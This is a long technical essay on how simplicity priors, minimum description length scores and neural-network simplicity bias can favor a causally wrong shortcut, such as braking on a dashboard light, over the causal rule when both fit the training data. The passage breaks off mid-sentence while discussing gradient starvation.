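# When simplicity priors favor causally wrong models that fit training data equally well

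## Two rules that fit the same data, and why only one survives a change

A simplicity prior is a preference for hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Some learning methods state this preference explicitly, and others have it implicitly because of how they work. Every learner needs some preference among rules, because many rules fit any finite set of examples. Simplicity is usually a good one, because a short rule that fits a lot of data tends to keep predicting well. But when two rules fit the data equally well and only one tracks what causes the outcome, the shorter rule may be the causally wrong one. Often nobody notices until conditions change, or until the learner begins to act and its actions affect the data it sees.

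*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with an example about driving. Engineers record a human driver, storing each camera image with the driver's action at that moment, and train a neural network to predict the action from the image. The network is then a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Training a policy by supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions is called imitation learning, or behavioral cloning. In one version, the images show both the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator light that comes on when the driver brakes. In another, the engineers mask the dashboard. Both networks fit the recordings, but only the network trained without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other network has learned to brake when the light is on.

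The brake light is an effect of braking, but it can predict braking because a stop lasts many frames. At ten frames a second, a three-second stop fills thirty frames, and the light is on for almost all of them. So two rules fit the recordings. The causal rule brakes when there is an obstacle ahead, using only variables that influence the driver's action. The shortcut brakes when the light is on, relying on a variable that correlates with the action in the recordings without causing it. The shortcut is much easier to write down. "Brake if this patch of the image is bright" takes a few lines of code, whereas the causal rule has to recognize pedestrians, stopped trucks and red signals at any distance and in any weather.

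The car is a constructed example, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports one from a physical robot. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the right direction to pull depended on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with horizontal pulling. The trained policy often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded 44% of the time, and rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%.

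### Causal graphs, confounders and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the car's graph, one arrow runs from the obstacle to the driver's braking and another from braking to the light a moment later, but none runs from the light to braking.

The light and the braking still correlate because of a confounder, a variable that influences both. De Haan and colleagues identify it as the state of the road and the driver's action one step earlier. If the driver was braking for an obstacle a tenth of a second ago, the light is on now. The obstacle is probably still there, so the driver is probably still braking.

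Correlation alone does not reveal this structure. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains that when two variables are correlated, either may cause the other, or a third may cause both. Passively observing the two variables is not enough to distinguish these cases without background knowledge or further assumptions. In the paper's example, the activity of two genes correlates equally well with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait weakens it, while knocking out the gene that only shares a cause with the trait has no effect on it.

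A knockout is an intervention. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the formal theory of causation, introduced the notation do(X) for setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, do(X) deletes every arrow that points into X and keeps the others. For the car, do(light on) means that a mechanic wires the indicator to a switch and flips it. Normally, seeing the light on is good evidence that the driver has been braking and that something is in the road. When the mechanic turns it on, the light is evidence of neither, and it doesn't make a driver on an empty road brake.

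There are four combinations of obstacle and light, and the two rules part ways on two of them:

| Obstacle ahead | Light | In the recordings | Causal rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Common | Brake | Brake |
| No | Off | Common | Drive on | Drive on |
| No | On | Rare or absent | Drive on | Brake |
| Yes | Off | Rare or absent | Brake | Drive on |

The human driver follows the causal rule in every row. On do(light on) with no obstacle, the third row, the shortcut brakes for nothing.

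Once the policy is driving, its own actions control the light, so this matters even if nobody tampers with the dashboard. The car sets off with the light off. When a pedestrian steps out, the policy does not brake because the light is off, and the light stays off because the policy does not brake. If something else sets off the brakes, the light comes on and the policy keeps braking after the road has cleared. This failure is called causal confusion: the imitator treats a correlate of the expert's action as its cause. De Haan and colleagues argue that a shift in what the policy encounters changes the link between the expert's action and its mere correlates, but not the link between the action and its causes. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have the right causal graph.

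### Why more of the same data changes nothing

Bayes' rule makes the role of the learner's preference exact. Write *S* for the shortcut, *C* for the causal rule and *D* for the recordings. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(C \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid C)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which is how much more credible the shortcut is than the causal rule given the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before any data. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the shortcut divided by their probability under the causal rule.

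When both rules give the same probability to every recorded action, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the examples are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1, so adding more doesn't change them. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the shortcut, they are still 1,000 to 1 after ten million frames.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that for almost all causal systems, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from passive observation do not fully determine the effects of interventions. More such data or more computation cannot close this gap, but outside knowledge, such as part of the causal graph, can. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise hold that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis.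 Behavioral cloning uses no such outside knowledge. It learns a policy from pairs of observations and actions and, as *GABRIL* (2025) points out, has no explicit mechanism to make the policy rely only on causal factors.

### Exact ties, near ties and shortcuts that predict better

How far the recordings leave the choice open depends on details of the dashboard and the camera.

Suppose the light responds within the same frame as the pedal. Every recorded frame then shows either an obstacle with the light on or no obstacle with the light off. The two rules are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same predictions on everything the training distribution can produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this kind of ambiguity to a lack of positivity, the requirement that every relevant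 combination of conditions could appear in the data. Here two of the four combinations of obstacle and light cannot occur, so the choice between the rules depends only on the prior.

If the light lags by one frame, the two rules disagree on two frames per stop. In the first frame of the stop, there is an obstacle and the driver brakes, but the light is still off. In the frame just after the stop, there is no obstacle and the driver does not brake, but the light is still on. With one stop per thousand frames, the shortcut is wrong on 0.2% of the data, so the rules are nearly equivalent, but the data now favor the causal rule. If each rule allows a 1% chance that the driver deviates from it, each of these frames divides the odds in favor of the shortcut by 99, and a single stop turns odds of 1,000 to 1 for the shortcut into roughly 10 to 1 against it. This calculation assumes an ideal Bayesian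 learner choosing between two fixed rules, and a trained network may not behave this way. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern for a learner that trades simplicity against fit. With little data, the learner settles on the simple shortcut, and it moves to the causal rule only once the better fit outweighs the extra complexity.

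The problem is worse when the driver can see things that the camera can't, such as a cyclist in the mirror. The light then carries information about the driver's braking that is missing from the windshield view. If one stop in ten has such a hidden reason, the causal rule misses all thirty frames of that stop. It then averages three errors per stop to the shortcut's two, so the shortcut predicts the training data better. The likelihood ratio favors the shortcut, and more data of the same kind favor it more.

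D'Amour and colleagues class this last situation as a structural failure. In their medical example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they already judge cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor on those data has to use the ink. A preference for simplicity does not cause failures of this kind and can even delay them. Marty and colleagues consider a rule that uses background details to infer which setting an image comes from. It predicts better than the causal rule but takes longer to describe, so a learner that prefers simpler rules uses the causal rule until it has a lot of data. That preference does not delay the failure in the brake light example, because the brake light rule is both shorter and a better predictor.

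The usual test of a trained model does not detect any of this. Developers set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part they held back. A good score supports claims only about further data from the same distribution. Exactly equivalent rules get identical scores. A nearly equivalent shortcut scores 99.8% in the example above, which looks like success to a developer who has one trained network and no causal rule to compare it with. Where the shortcut predicts better, developers who choose by held-out score will pick it. In one of de Haan and colleagues' video-game tests, the policy with the lower held-out error played worse.

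*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that the training objective by definition leaves behavior outside the training distribution unspecified, because it measures error only on data from that distribution. D'Amour and colleagues showed how much that behavior can vary. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but diverged on stress tests built to probe particular behaviors. A purely structural failure should produce the same defect in every copy, so the divergence is evidence that the failures were not purely structural.

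### Why learners prefer simple rules

A learner with no preference among hypotheses cannot learn. Suppose a task has yes-or-no labels and the learner is given an input that is not in the training data. For every labeling that fits the data and gives "yes" for the new input, another gives "no" and agrees with it everywhere else, so either answer is right for half of the labelings that fit. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s, reviewed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), use this argument to show that every learner scores 50% on unseen cases when averaged over all possible labelings. Leibniz had noticed a version of this problem when he observed that some equation will pass through all the ink spots shaken from a pen onto paper, but nobody would call it a law unless it was simple.

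In 1921, the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys turned that intuition into a prior, proposing that simpler equations should have higher probability before any data are seen. The modern form uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a fixed universal computer. A hypothesis *h* gets a prior weight of roughly 2<sup>−K(h)</sup>, so each additional bit of description halves the weight.

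The mathematical argument for such a prior rests on the scarcity of short rules. In a suitable code, at most 2<sup>k</sup> rules have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most e<sup>−εn</sup> of fitting *n* independent examples perfectly. The chance that any bad rule among the short ones slips through is therefore at most 2<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−εn</sup>. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state in a slightly more general form. With probability at least 1 − δ, a *k*-bit rule that fits all the data has an error rate of at most

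$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 100,000 independent examples and a 1% risk that the bound fails, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.7% for a 1,000-bit rule and about 35% for a 50,000-bit rule, which is too high to guarantee much.

The bound is only useful if short rules fit real data, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that they usually do. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more, but they compressed the labels of ordinary image and tabular datasets far below the size that random labels would need. A learner that favors simplicity assumes that the world resembles those datasets, and so far that assumption has worked.

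Philosophers have been less willing to treat simplicity as a general guide to truth. Karl Popper argued against Wrinch and Jeffreys that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes Elliott Sober's view that an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the background assumptions about the subject. Simplicity can also be measured in more than one way. De Haan and colleagues tried a prior that favors causal graphs in which fewer variables influence the expert's action. That prior can't separate the two rules for the car, because each uses exactly one variable. Only a measure that counts the work of recognizing an obstacle separates them, and it favors the rule based on the light.

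None of these arguments shows that the shorter rule must be the causal one. The bound assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Yang and colleagues stress that two rules can both fit the data, have comparable guarantees, and still disagree on inputs outside that distribution. In one of their examples, which does not involve causes, the task is to accept strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every binary string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that lists those two strings fits perfectly. That rule can be shorter than one that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

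Sober (2026), in the *Ockham's Razor* entry of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, finds no clean link between parsimony and causes, because a model with one common cause is sometimes simpler than a model with separate causes and sometimes more complex. The brake-light rule meets the bound's conditions as well as any rule could when the light responds within the frame. As long as a human is driving, it will keep predicting what the driver does with very little error.

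## How a description-length score chooses between two rules

The earlier brake-light calculation assumed prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the shortcut. A description-length score derives the odds from the lengths of the rules. If each additional bit halves a rule's prior weight, a rule ten bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of 2<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. A rule's fit to the data is also measured in bits, with fewer bits for a better fit, so a learner can add the two amounts and choose the rule with the smallest total.

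### Counting the bits in a rule and in the data

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object *x* is low if *x* is regular and high if it is random. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. The third is random but has about four times as many zeros as ones, so about 7,200 bits are enough to describe it. Rules also have a complexity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) define K(f) for a function *f* as the length of the shortest program that computes it.

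No algorithm can compute K for every object. Trying all programs in order of length doesn't work, because some never halt and no general test can identify them in advance. The length of any program that prints *x* is an upper bound on K(x). Practical methods use such bounds, or a more limited language in which a computer can find the shortest descriptions.

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle (MDL), first published in 1978, turns this into a method for choosing models. It selects the model that minimizes the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. The simplest version is the two-part code, which Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain with two people called Alice and Bob. In the car example, both have every camera frame, but only Alice knows when the driver braked, and she has to send Bob the driver's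 actions in as few bits as possible. She first sends a rule *p* that gives a probability for each action, at a cost of L(p) bits. Then she sends the actions in a code built from those probabilities. An action with probability 1/2 costs one bit, an action with probability 1/8 costs three, and in general an action *y* on frame *x* costs −log<sub>2</sub> p(y | x) bits. For *N* frames the total is

$$J(p, D_N) = L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

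The sum is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training minimizes, and MDL adds L(p) to it. As Shaw and colleagues explain, choosing L(p) amounts to choosing a prior, because a hypothesis with prior probability α has an ideal code length of −log<sub>2</sub> α. The rule with the lowest total therefore has the highest posterior probability.

### Each rule as a straight line

A particular set of recordings may happen to suit one rule, so Marty and colleagues average the total over all datasets of *N* examples from the true distribution, p\*. For a single input *x*, the average cost of a label splits into two terms:

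$$\sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y \mid x)} = \sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\log_2\frac{1}{p^*(y \mid x)} + \sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\log_2\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to encode it using the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of *p* from p\*, the average number of extra bits needed when using *p* instead. It is zero only when the rule's probabilities equal the true ones.

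The entropy is the same for every rule, so it can't affect the choice. Without it, the expected score is

$$\text{score}_N(p) = L(p) + N\,d(p), \qquad d(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Plotted against *N*, this is a straight line. It starts at the rule's description length and rises by *d*(*p*) bits with each example. If the shortcut *S* has the shorter description and the causal rule *C* the better fit, the lines cross at

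$$N^* = \frac{L(C) - L(S)}{d(S) - d(C)}$$

The shortcut has the lower score up to *N*\*, and the causal rule has the lower score from there on.

In the car example, suppose the light rule takes 20 bits to describe and the obstacle rule takes 2,000. A real obstacle detector would take far more. The driver brakes exactly when the camera shows an obstacle, so the obstacle rule predicts every action with certainty and *d*(*C*) is zero. The light still lags by one frame, but the recordings now come from stop-and-go traffic with ten stops per thousand frames, so the two rules disagree on 2% of frames.

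The light rule has to allow for its errors, because an action to which it gave probability zero would cost infinitely many bits. If it uses one level of confidence throughout, the cheapest is 98%. A correct prediction then costs −log<sub>2</sub> 0.98, about 0.029 bits, and a wrong one costs −log<sub>2</sub> 0.02, about 5.64 bits. The average is

$$0.98 \times 0.029 + 0.02 \times 5.64 \approx 0.141 \text{ bits per frame}$$

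The obstacle rule starts 1,980 bits behind, and 1,980 / 0.141 is about 14,000 frames. At ten frames a second, that is 23 minutes of driving. Rarer disagreement makes the light rule cheaper per frame and postpones the switch:

| Share of frames on which the rules disagree | Light rule's cost per frame | Frames before the obstacle rule has the lower score | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.141 bits | 14,000 | 23 minutes |
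| 0.2% | 0.021 bits | 95,000 | 2.6 hours |
| 0.02% | 0.0027 bits | 720,000 | 20 hours |
| None | 0 | Never | No limit |

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this dilution. A rule that saves Δ bits per example on a share π of the inputs saves about πΔ bits per example overall. The obstacle rule is better only on the rare frames where the light is misleading, so its average advantage per frame is small no matter how badly the light rule does on those frames. When the rules disagree on 2% of frames, the score switches to the obstacle rule after about 280 misleading frames, whereas a ten-bit gap closes after two.

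If the rules never disagree, both lines stay flat and 1,980 bits apart, so the odds for the light rule remain 2<sup>1980</sup> to 1. In the earlier variant with the unseen cyclist, the light rule's line starts lower and rises more slowly, so the lines never cross.

The light rule is a good choice in such cases by the standards of MDL. Grünwald reports Rissanen's view that a model is a language for describing regularities in the data, and that the method should not assume any "true state of nature" behind them. The link between the light and the braking is a real regularity in the recordings. Grünwald defends the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples. A strategy can be clever or stupid, but it is not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Neither term of the score measures what would happen if a mechanic switched the light by hand.

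### Measuring a network's description length by how fast it learns

The 20 and 2,000 bits were assumptions. Nobody knows the shortest program for a trained network, and the size of its file is a poor substitute. Blier and Ollivier worked with MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Sending the ten possible labels without any model takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code that stores a network's weights as 32-bit numbers takes more than 8.6 million, so by that measure the network is far more complex than the labels it predicts. They got a very different result with prequential coding, a method that grew out of work by the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1984. It works as follows:

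1. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on the training algorithm and the random seed.
2. Both run their networks on the first frame, which gives a probability for each action. Alice sends the true action in a code built from those probabilities, and Bob decodes it.
3. Both train their networks on that frame and its action, so the networks stay identical.
4. They repeat this for every frame. At the end, Bob has all the actions and an exact copy of Alice's trained network, although she never sent a weight.

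Blier and Ollivier sent the labels in blocks and retrained the network only between blocks. Sending all the MNIST labels this way took 4,100 bits, with a network that classified 99.5% of test images correctly. A network with very many weights can therefore have a short description.

That total covers both the labels and the network. To isolate the network's share, one subtracts what the same labels would have cost with the final network *p*<sub>N</sub> from the start:

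$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_i(y_i \mid x_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p_N(y_i \mid x_i)}\right]$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the network just before it trains on example *i*. The network's description length is the excess loss it accumulates before it has learned the rule. On a plot of the loss on each new example, this is the area between the curve and its final level. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

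The bit counts assumed for the car's two rules correspond to learning times. An untrained network that gives braking and not braking equal odds has a loss of one bit per frame. If the loss then falls in a straight line to its final level, the total excess loss is the area of a triangle. That area is 20 bits for the light rule if the network learns it in about 47 frames, and 2,000 bits for the obstacle rule if the network needs 4,000 frames.

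A model that predicts poorly at first also has to make up the extra bits before its total description length becomes the shorter one. Blier and Ollivier trained a large network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 1,000 examples, the network needed fewer bits than uniform guessing to encode new labels, but its total stayed above that of guessing until about 5,000 examples. The causal rule in the crossover calculation has to make up an early excess of bits in the same way.

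This measure does not count memorization as learning, provided that the final level comes from fresh data. For that level, Donoway and colleagues use the final network's loss on held-out examples. They show that with random labels the expected excess is zero, even if the network memorizes the whole training set, because nothing it stores helps predict the next label.

Prequential lengths are estimates, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains why they are not strict bounds. The code for the labels and network together gives an upper bound on their complexity, and so does the code for the labels given the network. The estimate subtracts the second length from the first, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. The paper compares the estimate with a more rigorous code, in which a student network trains on synthetic data from a teacher network and the description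 length adds up how much their predictions differ during training. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, although the two methods usually ranked datasets similarly. In the car example, tripling both description lengths would move the crossover from 14,000 frames to 42,000. An error that affected one rule more than the other could move it in either direction.

The estimate also depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues note that changing the learning rate can change the measured length, even with the same data and starting network. A rule can even have a very short program and still be unlearnable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of pseudorandom generators, where a short program and a short seed produce the whole sequence, but the sequence looks random to any observer with realistic computing power. The loss never falls, so the prequential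 measure detects almost no structure.

Standard training also may not find the model that minimizes a description-length score. Shaw and colleagues built a compact solution to an algorithmic task by hand and confirmed that their score favored it, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find it.

### Colored digits and the switch between rules

Marty and colleagues used prequential lengths to test whether networks switch rules at the dataset size that the score predicts. The task is to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image is at least 5. Each image comes from one of two environments, within which the correlations between features and labels stay fixed. Low digits are green and high digits are red in one environment, and the colors are reversed in the other. Some versions of the task also include a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost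 column. Each environment has its own bank of watermarks, so a network that has memorized both banks can tell which environment an image comes from.

Scenario A has no watermarks, and three quarters of the images come from one environment. Color therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and encoding the labels from color takes about 0.81 bits per image. Digit shape predicts the label perfectly but takes longer to learn. The score favors color on small datasets and digit shape on larger ones, as in the first rows of the brake-light table.

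In scenario B the causal rule is the simpler one. The environments are equally common, so color alone doesn't predict the label. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels before coloring the digits, so digit shape predicts the label correctly at most 85% of the time. A network that recognizes the watermark can identify the environment and combine it with color to get the label exactly, but this requires memorizing 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. The score favors digit shape at intermediate dataset sizes and the watermark rule once there is enough data to justify its length. The watermark rule would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

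To predict the switch points, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each rule. They shuffled every feature but one across the images, so that a network could learn only from that feature, and then measured the network's excess loss. They retrained from scratch at exponentially spaced dataset sizes because retraining after every example would have taken too much computation. They also allowed for half-learned rules, such as one that picks up only the coarse shapes of digits. These rules have shorter descriptions but predict less accurately, and each adds another straight line. The predicted rule at a given *N* is the one with the lowest line.

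Separately, they trained new networks on the original images at many dataset sizes. To check which feature each network used, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. In both scenarios, the feature the networks relied on most changed at about the predicted dataset size. In scenario B, reliance on digit shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and networks trained on larger datasets relied mainly on the watermark.

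The experimenters then varied the task. In scenario A, networks stopped relying on color sooner when it was a noisier guide. In scenario B, larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where prediction equals observation. Correlation alone can't show this, because it would be just as high if every prediction were too large by the same factor.

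Scenario A gives a lower bound on the data needed for the causal rule, *N*<sub>min</sub>, and scenario B gives an upper bound, *N*<sub>max</sub>. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting training data can therefore guard against complex rules that depend on the environment. This works only if *N*<sub>min</sub> is less than *N*<sub>max</sub>, and the same arithmetic shows that it may not be.

Suppose the car's driver sometimes brakes for things outside the camera's view, always at the same places. A third rule, the memory rule, adds a list of those places to the obstacle rule and identifies them by their buildings. The light rule still needs 0.141 bits per frame to encode its errors, the obstacle rule now needs 0.05, and the memory rule needs none. If the memory rule takes 5,000 bits to describe, the obstacle rule has the lowest score between about 22,000 and 60,000 frames. If the memory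 rule takes only 2,500 bits, the light rule has the lowest score up to about 17,500 frames and the memory rule has it after that, so the obstacle rule is never selected, however much data there is.

The correlation in this experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone, together with how well that feature predicts, indicates which feature the network will use when several are available. This is a narrower claim than "networks choose the shortest program," because the description lengths came from the same kind of network whose behavior they predicted. The result is still useful to a developer who can isolate the features, though few real datasets make that easy.

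The candidate rules also used separate sets of features. A score that compares only those rules switches abruptly from one to the next, whereas the networks changed gradually and used both features near the switch. Real tasks often have many partly predictive features that interact, and the rule that compresses the data best may blend them without relying mainly on any one. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the images were 32 by 32 pixels. Retraining at so many dataset sizes limited the test to that scale.

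### The choice of description language

Every description length presupposes a language. For Kolmogorov complexity, the standard reassurance is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \leq c$$

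A machine that reads *A* can run a program written in *B* if the program is preceded by an interpreter for *B* written in *A*. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on *x*. The same holds with *A* and *B* swapped, so *c* is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

This guarantee is weak for a choice between two rules. Changing the language could lengthen the light rule by *c* bits and shorten the obstacle rule by *c*, moving the gap between them by 2*c*. The gap is 1,980 bits, so the theorem can't rule out a reversal once the interpreter is longer than 990 bits, or about 124 bytes, and practical interpreters are much longer. Grünwald warns that on small samples the choice may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

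Shaw and colleagues note that the constant becomes negligible only as the complexity of the dataset grows. More data helps when the rules sometimes disagree. At 2% disagreement, shifting the gap by 1,000 bits moves the crossover by about 7,000 frames, and a learner with a million frames selects the obstacle rule either way. When the rules never disagree, the data add the same amount to both scores, so the choice of language can determine which rule scores better at every *N*.

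For the car, the choice of language matters most in describing the camera image. The light rule has a large lead because the image is described in pixels. If each frame instead arrived as a list of objects and their locations, "brake if there is an object in the lane ahead" might take 15 bits, and "brake if the brake lamp on the dashboard is lit" might take 20. The causal rule would then have prior odds of 32 to 1 in its favor, and those odds would remain even if the rules agreed on every recorded frame.

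If engineers build an object detector into the learner, it still has to turn pixels into objects, but its bits are left out of the comparison between the two rules. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) points out that a full account of the data's complexity must add the length of the learning algorithm to the prequential code. Marty and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining. A network that has already learned about many environments from other data may need few further examples to learn the causal rule, which shortens that rule's code on the new task. Architecture also affects the comparison. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats the family of models that sender and receiver share as an implicit prior over which hypotheses count as simple.

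Grünwald rejects the claim that MDL is therefore arbitrary. The later, "refined" form of MDL compares whole families of rules and measures a family's complexity by how many distinguishable patterns it can fit. That number does not depend on how the rules are written down. For example, Fechner's and Stevens's formulas for how bright a light appears each have two adjustable parameters. But when researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula, Stevens's fitted them better 67% of the time, because it is more flexible. Refined MDL penalizes Stevens's formula for that flexibility.

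In the car example, someone still has to choose the families of rules. If the inputs are the state of the light and the output of a ready-made obstacle detector, each input allows the same four rules: always brake, never brake, brake when the input is on, and brake when it is off. The two families are therefore equally complex. If the input is pixels, a family that can learn to detect obstacles is far more complex than one that reads a single patch, and refined MDL again favors the light rule.

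## Whether neural networks prefer the shorter rule

Ordinary training does not count the bits needed to describe a rule, so if networks favor short rules, the preference must come from something else. Marty and colleagues found that their small networks moved between features much as an optimal two-part compressor would, but this match does not show why they did so. Researchers use the term simplicity bias for the measured tendency of trained networks to end up with simple functions. They have proposed two main sources for it: the way a network's weights map to functions, and the order in which gradient descent, the standard training method, learns features.

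### Simple functions fill more of the weight space

A network's weights determine which function it computes, and many settings of the weights give the same function. Simple functions might have more of these settings, by analogy with computer programs. Suppose a computer runs long strings of random bits as programs. If the first *k* bits of a string fully specify a rule, the remaining bits can take any value, so a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of all strings computes that rule. Random programs therefore compute short rules far more often than long ones.

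Weights are not programs, but in 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported a similar pattern in networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, build on that result and test whether it explains why networks generalize. They used functions that take seven bits and answer yes or no. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so each function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> such tables. The complexity of a function, K̃(f), is an estimate based on how well a standard compression algorithm shrinks its table. If P(f) is the share of random weight settings that compute *f*, then approximately

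$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

for some constants *a* and *b*. Each additional bit of complexity lowers this limit by the same factor, as in an explicit simplicity prior.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no errors on them. Because 2<sup>64</sup> functions fit those rows equally well, only the prior distinguishes them. To vary the prior, they used networks with the tanh activation function, in which drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias toward simple functions. Networks initialized with a standard deviation of 1 predicted the remaining rows of simple targets much better than networks initialized with a standard deviation of 8. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training rows did no better than chance.

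Even in the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. That was not enough to make simple functions the usual result, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. If each has a probability of about 2<sup>−K</sup>, the two factors cancel and no level of complexity dominates. If the probability falls only as 2<sup>−0.9K</sup>, the functions at complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as they would be if the factors canceled, and a random setting of the weights will usually give a complex function.

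The same experiment shows how the bias can lead to the wrong rule. In the networks with the stronger bias, the function that training reached most often was usually simpler than the true one. It fitted every training row but was wrong on some of the other rows.

People train networks with gradient descent rather than by sampling weights at random, so the argument needs evidence linking the two. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior by an approximate likelihood and compared the result with the functions that gradient descent found. The prediction captured the main trends across targets and training set sizes. On the standard image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, widening the distribution of initial weights also made test performance worse. This evidence is less direct, because nobody can list a function's answers for every possible image. For the same reason, this method cannot determine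 what share of a driving network's weight settings computes the light rule or the obstacle rule.

### Gradient descent slows down once one feature fits

The second proposed source is gradient starvation, which Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, explains that an example the network already classifies well produces a very small gradient, so once one feature is enough to classify the training examples, little gradient remains for learning a second.

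A very small model of the car makes this concrete. Suppose the model's score for braking is a weighted sum of two signals, one from the light and one from an obstacle detector. Each signal is positive when the driver brakes and negative otherwise, and the two always agree. The model turns its score *z* into a probability of braking, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). If it gives the correct action a probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score has size 1 − *p*. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to 1 − *p* times the strength of that weight's signal. If both weights start at zero, then at any later time

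$$\frac{\text{contribution of the light to the score}}{\text{contribution of the obstacle to the score}} = \frac{s_L^2}{s_O^2}$$

where *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>O</sub> are the strengths of the two signals. The strength counts twice, once in how fast the weight grows and once when the weight multiplies the signal.

If the light's signal is ten times as strong as the obstacle's, the light contributes a hundred times as much to the model's score. When the model reaches 99% confidence, its score is about 4.6, and the obstacle contributes less than 0.05 of that. The gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so both weights now grow at a fiftieth of their initial rate. With the light masked, the model would reach the same confidence using the obstacle, but in about a hundred times as many steps. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the score is about −4.5, and the model drives on with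 99% confidence.

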